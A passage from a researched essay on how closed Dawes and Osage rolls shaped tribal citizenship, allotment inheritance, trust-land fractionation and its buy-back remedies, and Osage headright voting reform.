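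Existing members had a reason to object, since each new child reduced their share of what remained. In 1911 three Cherokees on the 1902 list sued to keep the later-born children out, arguing that the 1902 law had given everything left over to the people already enrolled. The Supreme Court ruled against them. Justice Van Devanter reasoned that the law was an act of Congress and not a contract, so Congress could change it until officials had carried it out. He added that the children "were not strangers to the tribe". Nobody was proposing to take back a parcel that a member already had.

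By 1906 the Interior Department had approved 94,232 people. That count came before nearly all the children whom the 1906 act let in.

| Nation | By blood | By marriage | Freedmen | Newborns under the 1905 act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee | 32,999 | – | 4,112 | – | 37,111 |
| Choctaw | 17,327 | 1,550 | 5,378 | 1,558 | 25,813 |
| Creek | 10,064 | – | 5,636 | 1,586 | 17,286 |
| Chickasaw | 4,991 | 623 | 4,730 | 567 | 10,911 |
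| Seminole | 1,899 | – | 857 | 355 | 3,111 |
| All five | 67,280 | 2,173 | 20,713 | 4,066 | 94,232 |

The Cherokee by-blood figure includes 196 Delawares whom the nation had adopted, and the Choctaw figure includes 1,356 people from Mississippi. The Creek and Seminole counts of newborns include Freedmen's children.

The 1905 act therefore raised the rolls by about 4%, and the 1906 act probably added more. According to Jo, the Cherokee roll closed with 41,798 names, about 4,700 more than in the earlier count, and minors must account for most of the rise. For the Chickasaws, the Kansas Historical Society's *Enrollment Cards of the Five Civilized Tribes, 1898-1914* lists 469 cards for minors by blood and 517 for Freedmen minors. Each card covered a family, so there may have been more children than cards.

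### The last day

The 1906 act also barred the Secretary of the Interior from approving anyone for enrollment after 4 March 1907, however good the claim. The Interior Department reported that Congress had allowed one year for work it estimated would take two, largely because of the applications for children. In January 1907 the department asked for at least another year and warned that people entitled to enroll would otherwise be left off, but Congress did not grant the extension.

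In the final week officials had 2,023 cases to examine and decide, or nearly 290 a day. The report estimated that these cases involved between 5,000 and 10,000 people. Some were Mississippi Choctaws, who normally had six months to move to the Choctaw-Chickasaw country after officials identified them. Several families were identified in the last week and could not have moved in time.

Hattie, Isaac and John Burris, aged five, four and three, were left off the roll because their names reached Washington a day late. Their father, a Choctaw Freedman on the approved roll, applied for them late in February 1907. The commissioner in Indian Territory approved them on 4 March and telegraphed their names to the department, but Access Genealogy's *List 6, Choctaw Freedmen* records that the telegram arrived on 5 March. That November, the commissioner included them in a list he reported of 52 similar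 cases.

### Late applications

The Burris children were on a longer list of 281 Choctaw Freedmen missing from the rolls, all but four of them minors. The approved roll of Choctaw Freedmen minors had 473 names, so more than a third of the known children had been left off. Much of this was due to a mistake by Tams Bixby, the commissioner in charge of enrollment. On the day the 1906 act passed, he signed a notice that he would not take applications for Choctaw and Chickasaw Freedmen's children. The act did not exclude Choctaw Freedmen's children, and on 17 July the department wired him to accept their applications. By then only eight of the 90 days for applying remained. The Interior Department's report estimated that about 500 children lost their places through the error.

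Cora Bailey was seven months old when someone applied to enroll her on 26 July 1906. The 90-day application period had ended the day before, so the commissioner refused her. Frances and Viola Brannon, aged three and one, got the same answer on the same day. All three children had a mother on the approved Freedmen roll.

Cherokee families missed the deadline for other reasons. Investigators held hearings in 1910 and 1911, and Access Genealogy's *List Of Persons Apparently Entitled To Enrollment In The Cherokee Nation* gives their findings child by child. William Christian had traveled to Muskogee to enroll his daughter Pearl and son Willie, but the commissioner told him the time had expired. James Bean's mother died in 1904 and his father in 1905, before Congress opened the roll to children his age. Investigators found him in the Cherokee Orphan Asylum, where nobody had applied to enroll him.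 Several other fathers refused to apply because they belonged to the Nighthawks, the group that opposed enrollment. Officials had enrolled one couple against their will and then overlooked their son.

These children all met the birth date that Congress had chosen, but a second deadline, for paperwork, kept them off the rolls, and no infant could meet it alone. The department argued in its report that Congress could fairly set a date of birth, but should then let officials finish enrolling the children who met it, and make those officials answer for delay "rather than the wards of the Government". The government already had the parents' names on file, so enrolling orphans like James would have taken little more than clerical work.

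Congress heard this case repeatedly. House committees held hearings on bills about the rolls in 1908 and 1910, and in 1913 the government printed the Interior Department's evidence for S. 7625, a Senate bill to help people whom officials had left off the rolls. A lawyer for the Choctaw Nation told the 1908 hearing that the tribe would not object to adding people who had been wrongly left off, as long as Congress could single them out. He reasonably worried that a general reopening would bring in claimants from Mississippi. When Senator Robert Owen of Oklahoma proposed adding about 400 specific names in 1914, a Mississippi senator tried to use the occasion to open the Choctaw roll to thousands of people in his own state.

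Congress adopted Owen's list on 1 August 1914, when it authorized the secretary to add the people named in a Senate document, including 41 Choctaws. Instead of land, they received twice the appraised value of an allotment, paid from tribal funds. The act did not change the birth-date limits, so children born after 4 March 1906 remained ineligible.

### What later-born children received

A Choctaw, Chickasaw, Cherokee or Creek child born on 5 March 1906 could not apply for an allotment. The child might inherit some of a parent's or grandparent's land, but often had to share it with brothers and sisters who already had parcels of their own.

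The tribes also had valuable property that had not been allotted to anyone. Between 1898 and 1929 the United States collected about $34.5 million from the common lands and property of the Choctaws and Chickasaws. The 1906 act directed that whatever remained after the tribes' debts were paid go in equal shares to "members then living" and to the heirs of dead members named on the final rolls. Since the Curtis Act counted later-born descendants as part of the tribe, someone could have read "members" to include them.

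The Court of Claims read the Choctaw agreement much more narrowly. The Choctaw Nation had sued over the 41 people added in 1914, who had each received $1,000 in per-head payments between 1916 and 1949. The total of $41,000 came to about $2 for each other person on the roll. Judge Littleton ruled against the nation, but his reasoning did not help people born later. He wrote that when the roll closed in 1907, everyone on it gained a personal right to a share of the undivided property, including income from minerals and the proceeds of future land sales. Congress could still correct its mistake by adding people who had met every requirement in 1907. If it had changed the requirements to admit others, it would have infringed the rights of those already enrolled, and the United States would have been liable.

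This explains why the Cherokee children won in 1912 and later children had so little chance. Before the roll closed, the leftover property belonged to the tribe, and Congress could give a newborn a share without legal difficulty. Once the roll closed, the list of owners was complete, so giving the same newborn a share would have meant taking something from a named person, even if the land had not yet been divided.

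Littleton supported his decision with the rule for gifts to a group in a will, and he distinguished capital from income, as Justice Dixon had in Australia. He let the group grow only by people who satisfied the 1907 rules, which included having been alive on 4 March 1906. A Choctaw born in 1910 therefore could not share in the income of 1920, although the comparison with wills, taken by itself, would suggest otherwise.

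A Choctaw couple on the roll might have a son born in 1905, whom they enroll, and a daughter born in 1910. The son gets a parcel, plus a payment each time the government distributes money, while the daughter gets neither. If both parents die and leave everything equally to their children, each child inherits the equivalent of one parcel and one set of payments, so the son has two of each and the daughter has one. If the couple had instead had four children after the son, each of the five would have inherited two-fifths of a parcel. The son would then have had 1.4 parcels, three and a half times as much as any of his siblings.

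### Citizenship by descent from a closed roll

According to the National Archives, all five nations still base membership on the Dawes Rolls and usually ask applicants to prove descent from someone listed there. A descendant born this year can become a citizen, as the Curtis Act's wording about descendants allowed, but has no claim to an allotment because the government assigned those more than a century ago.

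Missing the deadline usually did more damage to property rights than to citizenship. Pearl and Willie Christian did not need to be on the roll for their grandchildren to qualify, because their father was on it. But the damage could be lasting for someone with no enrolled parent. Andrew Ketcher, a Cherokee of about 29 in 1910, appeared on the tribe's 1896 census, but his Cherokee father had died before enrollment and his mother was white. The commission dismissed his application four days before the rolls closed. Unless Congress added him in 1914, his descendants would need another ancestor on the roll to qualify.

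For the Freedmen's descendants, it also matters which roll an ancestor was on. The commission kept separate rolls for citizens by blood and for Freedmen, and recorded a degree of Indian blood only for citizens by blood. Jo reports that around 300 of the 4,208 adult Cherokee Freedmen on the rolls had some Cherokee ancestry that the rolls did not show. The 1906 act made it hard to move from the Freedmen roll to the blood roll by requiring proof of a timely application for enrollment by blood.

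In 1979 the Muscogee (Creek) Nation adopted a constitution that limits citizenship to descendants of people on the "by blood" roll. An 1866 treaty had granted citizenship to the people the nation had enslaved, known as Freedmen. In July 2025 the nation's Supreme Court ruled that the treaty entitles two Freedmen descendants, Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy, to citizenship. The court told the citizenship board to accept future applicants with an ancestor on either the "by blood" roll or the Freedmen roll. The principal chief, David Hill, blocked the board from issuing cards until leaders decided how to change the constitution. Grayson and Kennedy sued in federal court on 23 July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Black members of Oklahoma Native American tribe file federal lawsuit* (2026). The Cherokee and Seminole nations have granted citizenship to Freedmen descendants after lawsuits.

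Hill has since asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that only a constitutional amendment and the legislative process can extend citizenship to Freedmen (Law360, *Muscogee Chief Says Court Can't Grant Freedmen Citizenship*). One of the plaintiffs' lawyers estimates that there are about 100,000 Black Creeks in the United States, compared with the 6,205 Creek Freedmen, including newborns, counted in 1906.

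## How inheritance divided allotted land

A Choctaw child born in 1910, after the Dawes Rolls closed, could usually get allotted land only by inheriting it. The same was true for children on many other reservations once officials had finished assigning land there under the General Allotment Act of 1887, which provided allotments of 80 to 320 acres. Inheritance could pass land to later-born people without a new list, but many of them received shares too small to use.

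The federal government kept legal title to each allotment as trustee, while the owner had the right to its use and income. Congress created the trust to keep new owners from losing their land in bad deals. It meant the trust to last 25 years, but much of the land is still in trust today.

### Undivided shares

When an allottee died, each heir usually inherited an undivided interest, which is a fraction of the whole tract rather than a particular part of it. The division of these interests among more and more heirs is called fractionation.

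Suppose a woman with 160 acres leaves them to her four children, each child leaves their share to four children of their own, and those grandchildren do the same. The tract has four owners, then 16, then 64. Each of the 64 owns the equivalent of 2.5 acres, but none of them can fence off 2.5 acres and farm them. If a rancher rents the whole tract for $4,000 a year, each owner gets $62.50.

None of the 64 owners can lease out the land alone. According to the Department of the Interior's *Ten Years of Restoring Land and Building Trust* (2023), a farm or grazing lease needs the agreement of owners holding more than half of the tract, which here means 33 people. A home or business lease needs 90% if the tract has two to five owners, so all four of the original children would have had to sign. The threshold falls to 80% for six to ten owners, 60% for 11 to 19, and 50% for 20 or more.

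Large families were only part of the reason inheritance divided allotted land. Suppose every couple had two children, so the population stayed level, and every original husband and wife had 160 acres each. Three generations later, each descendant would still own the equivalent of 160 acres, but as a one-eighth share in each of eight great-grandparents' tracts. They would need the consent of several other families to farm any of it.

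Real holdings were even more scattered. The average tract on the Lake Traverse Reservation in the Dakotas had 196 owners, and the average owner held interests in 14 tracts, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Hodel v. Irving* (1987).

Owners of trust land seldom sold up or bought one another out, though landowners elsewhere often can. The Supreme Court's *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997) explains that federal restrictions made small interests hard to transfer and that, because states could not tax the land, owners had no yearly tax bill to push them into selling. Many people also died without wills, so their land went to all their heirs under state law. Congress had allowed allottees to make wills since 1910, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of the Interior's Tribal Probate Process* notes that wills conflict with some tribes' religious beliefs.

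### Tract 1305

In *Hodel v. Irving*, the Supreme Court described Tract 1305, a 40-acre parcel at Lake Traverse. It had 439 owners and earned $1,080 a year. The owner with the largest share received $82.85 of that, and a third of the owners received less than five cents each. The smallest share earned one cent every 177 years. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that manages trust land, estimated that administering the tract cost $17,560 a year, more than twice what the land would have sold for.

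The paperwork cost $40 per owner, while the average owner received about $2.50. Fewer than 30 of the 439 owners could have received enough to cover that cost. Any inheritable share could eventually earn less than it costs to administer, because the cost of keeping track of an owner doesn't fall as the share gets smaller.

The Department of the Interior has since updated the figures for this tract:

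| Year | Owners | Yearly income | Value of the land | Yearly administrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 439 | $1,080 | $8,000 | $17,560 |
| 2003 | 505 | $2,000 | $22,000 | $42,800 |
| 2022 | 1,192, plus the tribe | $6,422 | – | – |

By 2022 the tribe held about 44% of the tract. Sixty-one of the other owners were dead, and their heirs were waiting for officials to settle the estates. Rents had risen, but the smallest share now earned one cent every 1,073 years.

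### Land that left Native ownership

Allotment also led tribes to lose about 90 million acres before Congress ended the policy in 1934, a much larger loss that had little to do with heirs. On many reservations the government declared the land left over after allotment "surplus" and opened it to settlers. Under a 1906 law, officials also gave allottees they considered "competent and capable" full title, which allowed them to sell. A family with one child in each generation could therefore still lose its undivided tract to a buyer.

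Restrictions on sale helped keep land in Native hands, but they also made fractionation worse. Congress relaxed the restrictions early for the Five Tribes. In 1908 it lifted them from the allotments of people with less than half Indian blood. Under a 1947 law, other land lost its protection whenever an heir with less than half Indian blood inherited it, until Congress repealed the rule in 2018. The Department of the Interior reports that a little more than 2% of the roughly 16 million acres that members of the Five Tribes received is still restricted. Tribal citizens may still own some of the rest under ordinary title.

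A ban on selling claims to space, discussed in the section on AI proposals, would create the same risk of fractionation if holders could leave a claim to several heirs. Letting co-owners sell to one another would reduce that risk.

### Returning the smallest shares to tribes

Officials recognized the problem long before they did much about it. A 1928 study found fractionated land wasteful and nearly impossible to administer. In 1934 a congressman complained of heirs who received a cent a month in rent. The government stopped allotting land that year, but ownership of existing parcels kept dividing. By 1960 about half of the 12 million acres of allotted trust land had more than one owner, and more than 3 million acres were in parcels with over six owners. In 1961 an Interior Department task force proposed transferring small interests to tribes and paying the owners, but Congress took no immediate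 action.

Congress passed the Indian Land Consolidation Act in 1983. If an interest amounted to 2% or less of a tract and had earned under $100 in the previous year, it went to the tribe when its owner died, and the owner's family received no payment. In the 160-acre example, each of the 64 great-grandchildren owns about 1.6% and earns $62.50, so the tribe would own the whole tract once they had all died. Land that had belonged to named individuals would again belong to the whole tribe, including members born later.

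The law took effect when the president signed it on 12 January 1983. On 2 March, the Bureau of Indian Affairs wrote to its area offices about the law and explained how owners could avoid losing their interests, for example by buying enough from co-owners to exceed 2%. Chester Irving, a member of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, died on 18 March. Mary Poor Bear-Little Hoop Cross died the same month. Her will left her property to her five young children, but the tribe stood to take 26 of her interests, which the bureau valued at about $2,700 in total. Representatives of both families were among those who sued.

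The Supreme Court ruled for the families in *Hodel v. Irving*. Justice O'Connor agreed that consolidating the land was an important public purpose and that consolidated land was more productive. But an interest that produced little income could still be worth a substantial sum, and the law stopped people from passing it on by will or through ordinary inheritance, even to an existing co-owner, which would have reduced the number of owners. Taking away this right without payment violated the Constitution.

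O'Connor suggested that Congress could adopt narrower rules, such as forbidding owners to divide small interests any further or sending an interest to the tribe only if the owner had not named an heir. Justice Stevens added that the government could buy the interests or give owners a reasonable time to combine them.

Congress had amended the law in 1984, while the case was in the lower courts. The new version let an owner leave a small interest to someone who already owned part of the same tract. Officials also had to consider whether the interest could earn $100 in any of the five years after the death, and tribes could write their own rules with the government's approval.

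William Youpee, of the Fort Peck Reservation in Montana, died in 1990 and left each of his interests to a single descendant. The interests were worth $1,239 in total. In *Babbitt v. Youpee*, eight of the nine justices held that the amended law was unconstitutional too. Justice Ginsburg wrote that the amendment let owners leave their land to very few people, and the lower court had observed that these were unlikely to include the owners' children or grandchildren. The law blocked Youpee's bequests even though they would not have added an owner to any tract and so would not have worsened fractionation.

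Together, the two decisions made it very hard for Congress to undo the division of land without paying the owners. Congress had turned common land into property that people could leave to their families, and it could not just take that property back for the tribe, even when a share earned less than a dollar a year.

### One heir for each small share

The American Indian Probate Reform Act of 2004 took a more limited approach by passing an interest of less than 5% of a tract to a single heir when the owner dies without a will. The family keeps the interest, and the number of owners doesn't grow.

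In the 160-acre example, this rule would take effect late. The 16 grandchildren each own 6.25%, so their interests would still be divided among all their children. Each interest would pass to one person only when the 64 great-grandchildren died, and the tract would stay at about 64 owners. The rule would have stopped Tract 1305 from being divided further, but would not have made it usable.

It also excludes most of the next generation. If an owner with four children dies without a will, three of them get nothing from that tract. Parents can avoid this by writing a will, but dividing the interest among all four would increase the number of owners again. A family whose land can't easily be sold or physically split has to choose between including every child and keeping the number of owners down.

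### The Cobell buy-back

Buying interests from willing owners avoids the constitutional objection. Congress funded a $5 million pilot program on three Wisconsin reservations in 2000 and made the program permanent in 2004. Far more money came from a lawsuit that Elouise Cobell and four others filed in 1996 against the government for mishandling income from land it held in trust for about 500,000 people. They settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, including $1.9 billion for a fund to consolidate land.

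The government bought interests at their appraised value and put them in trust for the tribe whose reservation the land was on. Someone who owned 1% of a tract worth $64,000 would receive $640, plus $75 per offer for doing the paperwork. A seller's children could no longer inherit the interest, but as members of the tribe they could benefit from the land like all other members, including those born later. The 1983 law would also have given the land to the tribe, but without paying anyone.

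The purchases ran from December 2013 to November 2022. The Department of the Interior reports that it spent about $1.69 billion on land, $150 million on administration and $60 million on scholarships. It bought about 1.07 million interests, equivalent to nearly 3 million acres. Owners turned down most of the $4.3 billion it offered, and acceptance rates ranged from 2.4% at one location to 79.1% at another.

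The program bought 1.07 million interests, but it reduced fractionation by less than that because about 465,000 others appeared during the buying. Some came from deaths and some from updates to old records, including those of the Five Tribes. The number of interests that officials counted as available to buy fell 20%, from about 2.98 million in 2013 to 2.38 million when buying ended. The program never made purchases at 63% of the roughly 150 locations with fractionated land.

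### Effects on land use and income

The best evidence that fractionation prevents people from using land comes from individual projects. At Casamero Lake in the Navajo Nation, residents drove on dirt roads because the tribe could not get permission to pave them. In ICT's *Land Buy-Back Program Means Stronger Navajo Nation, Paved Roads*, Leonard Tsosie, who represented the area on the tribal council, said that one tract had 400 separate interests and "we can't find half of those people". After the buy-back, the tribe no longer had to find all the owners, and it finished the road.

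Across the 53 locations where the program bought land, the number of tracts in which a tribe owned at least half rose from about 12,500 to 26,500. On the Blackfeet Reservation in Montana, the number of tracts with a tribal majority rose from 157 to more than 2,980. A tribe that owns more than half of a tract can approve a farm lease by itself. These figures do not measure how much more the land produces.

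Tribes had collected more than $105 million from the purchased land by the time of the Department of the Interior's report. Over roughly nine years, that is about six cents for each dollar the government paid for the land. The comparison understates the benefit, because the government bought some of the land late in that period and because roads and wildlife habitat may bring in no rent. It also doesn't show what the land would have earned if the original owners had kept it.

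The department also estimated that the program added $2.09 billion to the American economy and supported about 20,400 jobs. Its analysts used an input-output model, which traces how money moves between businesses, to calculate the effects of landowners' households spending the payments. Giving the same households the same amount for any other reason would have produced much the same result, so the estimate is almost no evidence of the value of consolidating land.

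In the 2022 fiscal year, 64% of about 101,000 fractionated tracts brought no money into their owners' trust accounts. Having too many owners could explain this, but so could poor soil. The 1928 study found that many Native people lived on land from which even an experienced farmer "could scarcely wrest a reasonable living". Some owners may also live on a tract or use it themselves without paying rent. Other tracts lie among parcels that non-Native buyers acquired long ago, which can make grazing or building a road difficult even if the tract has only one owner.

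To measure the effect of inheritance alone, researchers would need to compare tracts with similar soil, access and neighbors but different numbers of owners. To measure the effect of land sales, they would need to compare tracts with the same number of owners but different amounts of sold land around them. The department's totals don't allow either comparison, so although they support the claim that fractionation blocks some projects and is expensive to manage, they can't be used to determine how much income Native families have lost because of it.

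### Shares still dividing

When the program ended, the Department of the Interior predicted that fractionation would exceed its earlier level within 15 years unless the government kept buying interests. A department official had warned Congress in 2009 that solving the problem would probably take $6 billion to $8 billion. At the average price the program paid, about $1,580 per interest, the remaining 2.38 million would cost around $3.7 billion, but some could cost much more because the program avoided land with valuable minerals.

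The government asked Congress for $80 million for 2023 to keep pace with the expected growth, and Congress provided $8 million. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (2026) lists only $4 million for land consolidation in each of 2025 and 2026 and nothing in its request for 2027. The White House had already planned to eliminate the program in 2025, as the news site Indianz.Com reported in *'Absolutely unacceptable'* (2025). The House committee's proposal for 2027 also contains no money for the program, according to the Indigenous Food and Agriculture Initiative's *FY27 House Committee Mark Interior* (2026).

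At the earlier average price, $4 million buys about 2,500 interests a year. Between 2013 and 2022, roughly 50,000 new interests appeared per year, including those from the record updates.

The government is also falling behind in settling the estates of people who owned trust land. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2026 that the number of cases had risen from about 19,000 in 2013 to 55,000 in 2026 (*Many American Indian and Alaska Native Families Wait Years*). Most cases now take about four years to prepare and another year to decide, and the office that holds the hearings has lost 70% of its probate staff.

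By law, the Interior Department must process every estate, however little it is worth, and notify the land's co-owners. One tract on the Crow Creek Reservation in South Dakota had nearly 1,150 co-owners in 2022. Families may have to pay $20 to $85 for a single document to prove who the heirs are, which can be more than the inherited share will earn in their lifetimes.

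## Osage headrights and Menominee shares

People who inherited a small share of an allotted tract often couldn't use the land. The Osage Tribe, in what is now northern Oklahoma, avoided part of that problem by dividing only the surface of its reservation. It kept the oil and gas in common and divided the income among the people on a closed roll. For most of the next century, a person needed a share of that income to vote in tribal elections. The Menominee Tribe of Wisconsin had a closed roll with similar effects from 1954, but only for 19 years.

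### The Osage roll and its headrights

The Osage bought their reservation with money from the land they gave up in Kansas. They owned it outright, which gave them some bargaining power when the government wanted to allot it. Mark Freeman, an 83-year-old member of the tribal council, told this history to the House Committee on Resources in Tulsa in 2004. The hearing record, *H.R. 2912, To Reaffirm the Inherent Sovereign Rights of the Osage Tribe* (2004), also contains testimony from younger Osages who had no share and no vote.

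The allotment act of 28 June 1906 (U.S. Congress, 1906) started from the roll as it stood on 1 January 1906 and added children born before 1 July 1907 to people on that roll. The final list had 2,229 names. According to an Osage Nation fact sheet, each person chose three 160-acre parcels and then received an equal share of the remaining land, for a total of 657 acres. A federal agent chose land for any adult who refused to, so opponents of allotment still received land.

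The cut-off date was a year after the act passed. A baby born on 30 June 1907 would get 657 acres and a share of the oil income, but one born a day later would get neither. Freeman testified that people had induced labor in some mothers so that their children would be born in time for an allotment. He was born more than a decade later and must have heard this from others, but the year's notice did give families time and a reason to try it.

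The tribal council leased the oil and gas with the approval of the Secretary of the Interior. After deductions for schools and administration, the government paid the royalties to the people on the roll in equal shares every quarter. The right to one of these shares is called a headright. A hypothetical payout of $22.29 million would come to $10,000 per headright.

Congress first planned to keep the minerals in common for only 25 years, after which they would go to whoever owned the land above them. Freeman said that people leasing and buying Osage land expected to get the oil too. Congress instead kept extending the period and eventually made the common ownership permanent. Without those extensions, one family could have had an oilfield under its allotment while its neighbors had no oil, and many of the new mineral owners would not have been Osage.

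Congress assigned the mineral income to named people and their heirs. Because the minerals stayed undivided, the government could instead have recounted the tribe's members before each payment, as Justice Dixon's rule for trust income would allow. Even a yearly recount would not have treated every generation alike, because later generations cannot sell oil that has already been sold.

### One family's headrights

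Suppose a husband and wife were both on the roll. Their daughter Rose, born in May 1907, was on it too, but their son Henry, born in 1910, was not. The family therefore had three headrights. When the parents died, Rose and Henry each inherited one, which left Rose with two and Henry with one. For simplicity, assume that both married people without headrights and outlived their spouses.

Rose had one child, who inherited everything. Henry had two daughters and a son. In his will he divided his headright between his daughters and left the son his house and land.

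| Grandchild | Headrights | Yearly income | Votes under the rules in force in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose's only child | 2 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Henry's elder daughter | 1/2 | $5,000 | 1/2 |
| Henry's younger daughter | 1/2 | $5,000 | 1/2 |
| Henry's son | 0 | $0 | 0 |

Henry's will might have been fair in money terms, if the house and land were worth as much as half a headright, but it also took away his son's chance to vote. Mrs. Howard West, a 78-year-old headright holder, described a similar case in a letter to the committee. A father left land to two brothers because he wanted the headrights to support his younger children, and the brothers were never able to vote or hold office.

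A small fraction of a headright is more useful than a small fraction of a farm. The council leases the whole mineral estate at once, so the fraction's owner doesn't need the consent of any co-owners, and splitting a headright doesn't prevent drilling. In this example, one 64th of a headright would pay only about $156 a year.

Freeman said that owners could not sell or give away a headright during their lives, so most younger Osages had to wait for a death and hope for a favorable will. When he was eight or nine, cousins who had inherited headrights from dead relatives laughed at him and said that they were Osage and he wasn't. A few years later he understood that he had no headright "because I had my momma". He later drove his mother and his wife to tribal elections but could not go inside. His wait lasted until his mother died in 1992, aged 91, and he first voted in 1994, at 73. None of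 his 25 grandchildren had a headright when he testified.

### How votes came to follow headrights

As long as everyone on the roll had exactly one headright, it made no difference whether the tribe counted votes by person or by headright, but it did once people began inheriting headrights. Until the late 1950s, Osage voters had equal votes however small their interest in the minerals, and people with no interest could not vote.

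In 1957 a House committee told the Bureau of Indian Affairs to report on a proposal to represent adults who had no headrights. The bureau apparently did nothing, according to a footnote by Judge Bobby Baldock (1997) in *Fletcher v. United States*. Soon afterwards, the Bureau of Indian Affairs (1958) proposed a change that favored the largest holders, making each vote "in proportion to each person's interest in the Osage estate". It compared the voters to stockholders and said the change would make the estate's administration more businesslike. Someone with two headrights, who had the same vote as the owner of a 64th of one, would have 128 times as much.

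The comparison with stockholders was reasonable for decisions about drilling leases, but the council also governed the tribe. Counting the votes was also hard. Election officials had been calculating ballot values to many decimal places, so the Bureau of Indian Affairs simplified the rules in 1962.

By 2004 a little over 4,000 people owned headrights or parts of them, while almost 16,000 had federal certificates of Osage descent. If a child inherited a headright, nobody could cast its vote until the child turned 18. Rosemary Wood, a former council member who owned more than one share, described the tribal government as "more closely resembling apartheid than democracy".

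Federal courts and officials also treated people without headrights as non-members. Jessica Moore, a college freshman, had Osage ancestors on both sides and a mother on the tribal council. She told the committee that she could not apply for scholarships that required tribal enrollment, or for a federal permit to have the eagle feathers she needed for traditional dances. Cherise Lookout, 23, whose great-grandfather had long been principal chief, said the University of Oklahoma had not recognized her as Native American. She added that the university had received headrights from Osages, but the scholarship they funded was open only to male members of the tribe.

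It is less clear how much people without headrights lost in federal services. The Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *To Reaffirm the Inherent Sovereign Rights of the Osage Tribe* (2004) describes them as missing out on "important services and benefits". But the Congressional Budget Office estimated in the same report that the reform would cost the government nothing, because federal agencies already served all Osages. Both claims could be right if the losses came mainly from universities and particular rules, such as those for eagle feathers. Nobody disputed that people without headrights had no say in tribal government.

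### Petitions and lawsuits

In the early 1970s, three young men without headrights, one of them West's son, asked Senator Henry Bellmon to introduce a bill widening the vote. Bellmon wanted 300 signatures first, and they collected them. West recalled that the bill failed because too many headright holders thought the majority would use its votes to redistribute the mineral income, although supporters had promised that it would not.

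Freeman estimated in 2004 that about 20,000 people would qualify for membership by descent. If they had all shared a $22.29 million payout equally, each would have received about $1,115, and the owner of a full headright would have lost almost 90% of their headright income.

The Bureau of Indian Affairs (1975) drew up lists of all adults of Osage descent so that it could send them a proposed bill and a ballot. It stressed that the lists would not affect the tribal roll or headrights.

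In *Logan v. Andrus*, seven headright owners argued that the Osage council had no general power to govern and that federal officials were letting it spend trust money on matters unrelated to the minerals. An appeals court ruled against them in 1981. It held that the council was the government of the whole tribe, which included thousands of Osages who had no vote. The court did not decide whether restricting the vote was lawful, because the owners could already vote and so could not bring that complaint.

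Four people of Osage descent, including some without headrights, sued over the question in 1990. Instead of ruling on their claims, the trial judge set up a commission to write a new constitution and ordered a referendum in which descendants of people on the roll could vote. A majority approved the constitution in February 1994, and voters then elected a president and a national council. The old council kept its role in managing the minerals.

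The old council appealed and won in 1997. Judge Baldock held that the tribe was immune from the suit and that the trial judge should have decided that question first. He also held that only Congress could replace the form of Osage government it had fixed in 1906. His decision abolished the new government and restricted the vote to headright owners again. He did not decide whether that restriction violated equal protection.

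The 1994 constitution left ownership of the minerals under the 1906 rules, so fear of losing income can't fully explain why the council appealed. The council also stood to lose its authority over everything other than the minerals. West thought an earlier council had refused to consider reform partly because its members did not want to dilute their power.

### Separating citizenship from mineral income

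Headright holders supported the next attempt. Robert Yarbrough, who chaired the Osage Shareholders Association, told the House Committee on Resources that his members would have no objection "as long as the headright shares are protected". He had favored one person, one vote since he was 17, and the association knew this when it elected him.

The bill became law on 3 December 2004. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 108–431* (2004) reinterpreted the old roll as a list of people entitled to land and mineral income, "not membership in the Osage Tribe for all purposes". The tribe could now choose its own members and form of government, as long as this did not reduce anyone's mineral share. The law therefore protected holders' income from the new majority it created, whereas in the 1970s they had only an assurance that a new majority would leave their income alone.

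Osage voters adopted a constitution in 2006. Citizenship now passes to all lineal descendants of the people on the original roll, and adult citizens elect the principal chief and a legislature whether or not they own a headright. Headright holders elect a separate body, the Osage Minerals Council, which manages the mineral estate. A child born to an Osage citizen today can become a citizen, but has to inherit a headright, or part of one, to share in the quarterly payments.

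The two governments still hold separate elections. Pablo (2026) reported in *Osage Minerals Council recount results in incumbents' ouster* that a recount overturned the Minerals Council results in June 2026. Citizens elected a new principal chief the same month. Pablo (2026) reported in *Just months after electing a new chief, many Osage Nation citizens want* that by November many of them wanted him out, partly over the closure of an immersion school. Before the reform, most of the tribe's adults would have had no vote on whether to keep him.

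### Headrights outside the tribe

While Osages without headrights waited to inherit, some headrights passed to people and institutions with no Osage ancestry. The 1906 act let a headright descend to legal heirs under Oklahoma law. Heirs could include a spouse, and the act did not require them to be Osage. From 1906 to 1978, the Secretary of the Interior allowed non-Indians to receive headrights or the income from them, according to Verified News Network's *Minerals Council continues discussion on headright legislation*.

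Some of these transfers were gifts, and others followed crimes. Because a headright could pass to a spouse, someone could marry into an Osage family and profit from a death. In the 1920s, a number of Osages were murdered for their money. Freeman told the committee that the murder case people had read about was only one of several. He also blamed the guardians the legal system appointed to manage Osages' affairs, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs for how it oversaw them.

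Freeman estimated that non-Osages owned about 25% of headrights, or roughly 557. The figure is probably still close to a quarter, since the law has allowed few transfers in either direction. These owners, who include churches, universities, private trusts and oil companies, receive the income but do not vote. Until 2004, an Osage without a headright had neither the income nor the vote.

Lillie Morrell Burkhart, an Osage woman who owned more than two headrights, left her home, land and headrights to the Oklahoma Historical Society when she died in 1967. She wanted the house to be a memorial to her ancestor, Chief White Hair. Public Radio Tulsa (2023) reported that the bequest has paid more than $1 million since 1984, adjusted for inflation. Jessica Moore, who could not enroll in the tribe at the time, spent three summers cataloguing Osage documents at the memorial.

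In 1978 Congress banned further transfers of headrights to non-Osages, except for life estates, which pay the holder only until death. The ban did not return headrights that had already left Osage ownership. Principal Chief Jim Gray told the committee about a rare exception, in which an estate auctioned two and a half headrights to Osage bidders only, and all of them sold.

By 2023 the historical society wanted to return its headrights to the Osage Nation, but the law made this difficult. Frank Lucas, the congressman who sponsored the 2004 act, began working on a bill to make returns easier. Herrera reported that Geoffrey Standing Bear, then principal chief, called the existing law "a one-way street" and in October 2024 asked citizens to press for a change. Lawyers for the Nation and the Minerals Council were helping to draft the bill, which would have to alter a 1984 amendment to the allotment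 act. Verified News Network's *Can new legislation help recover a lost headright?* describes a draft that still needed work before going to Lucas's office.

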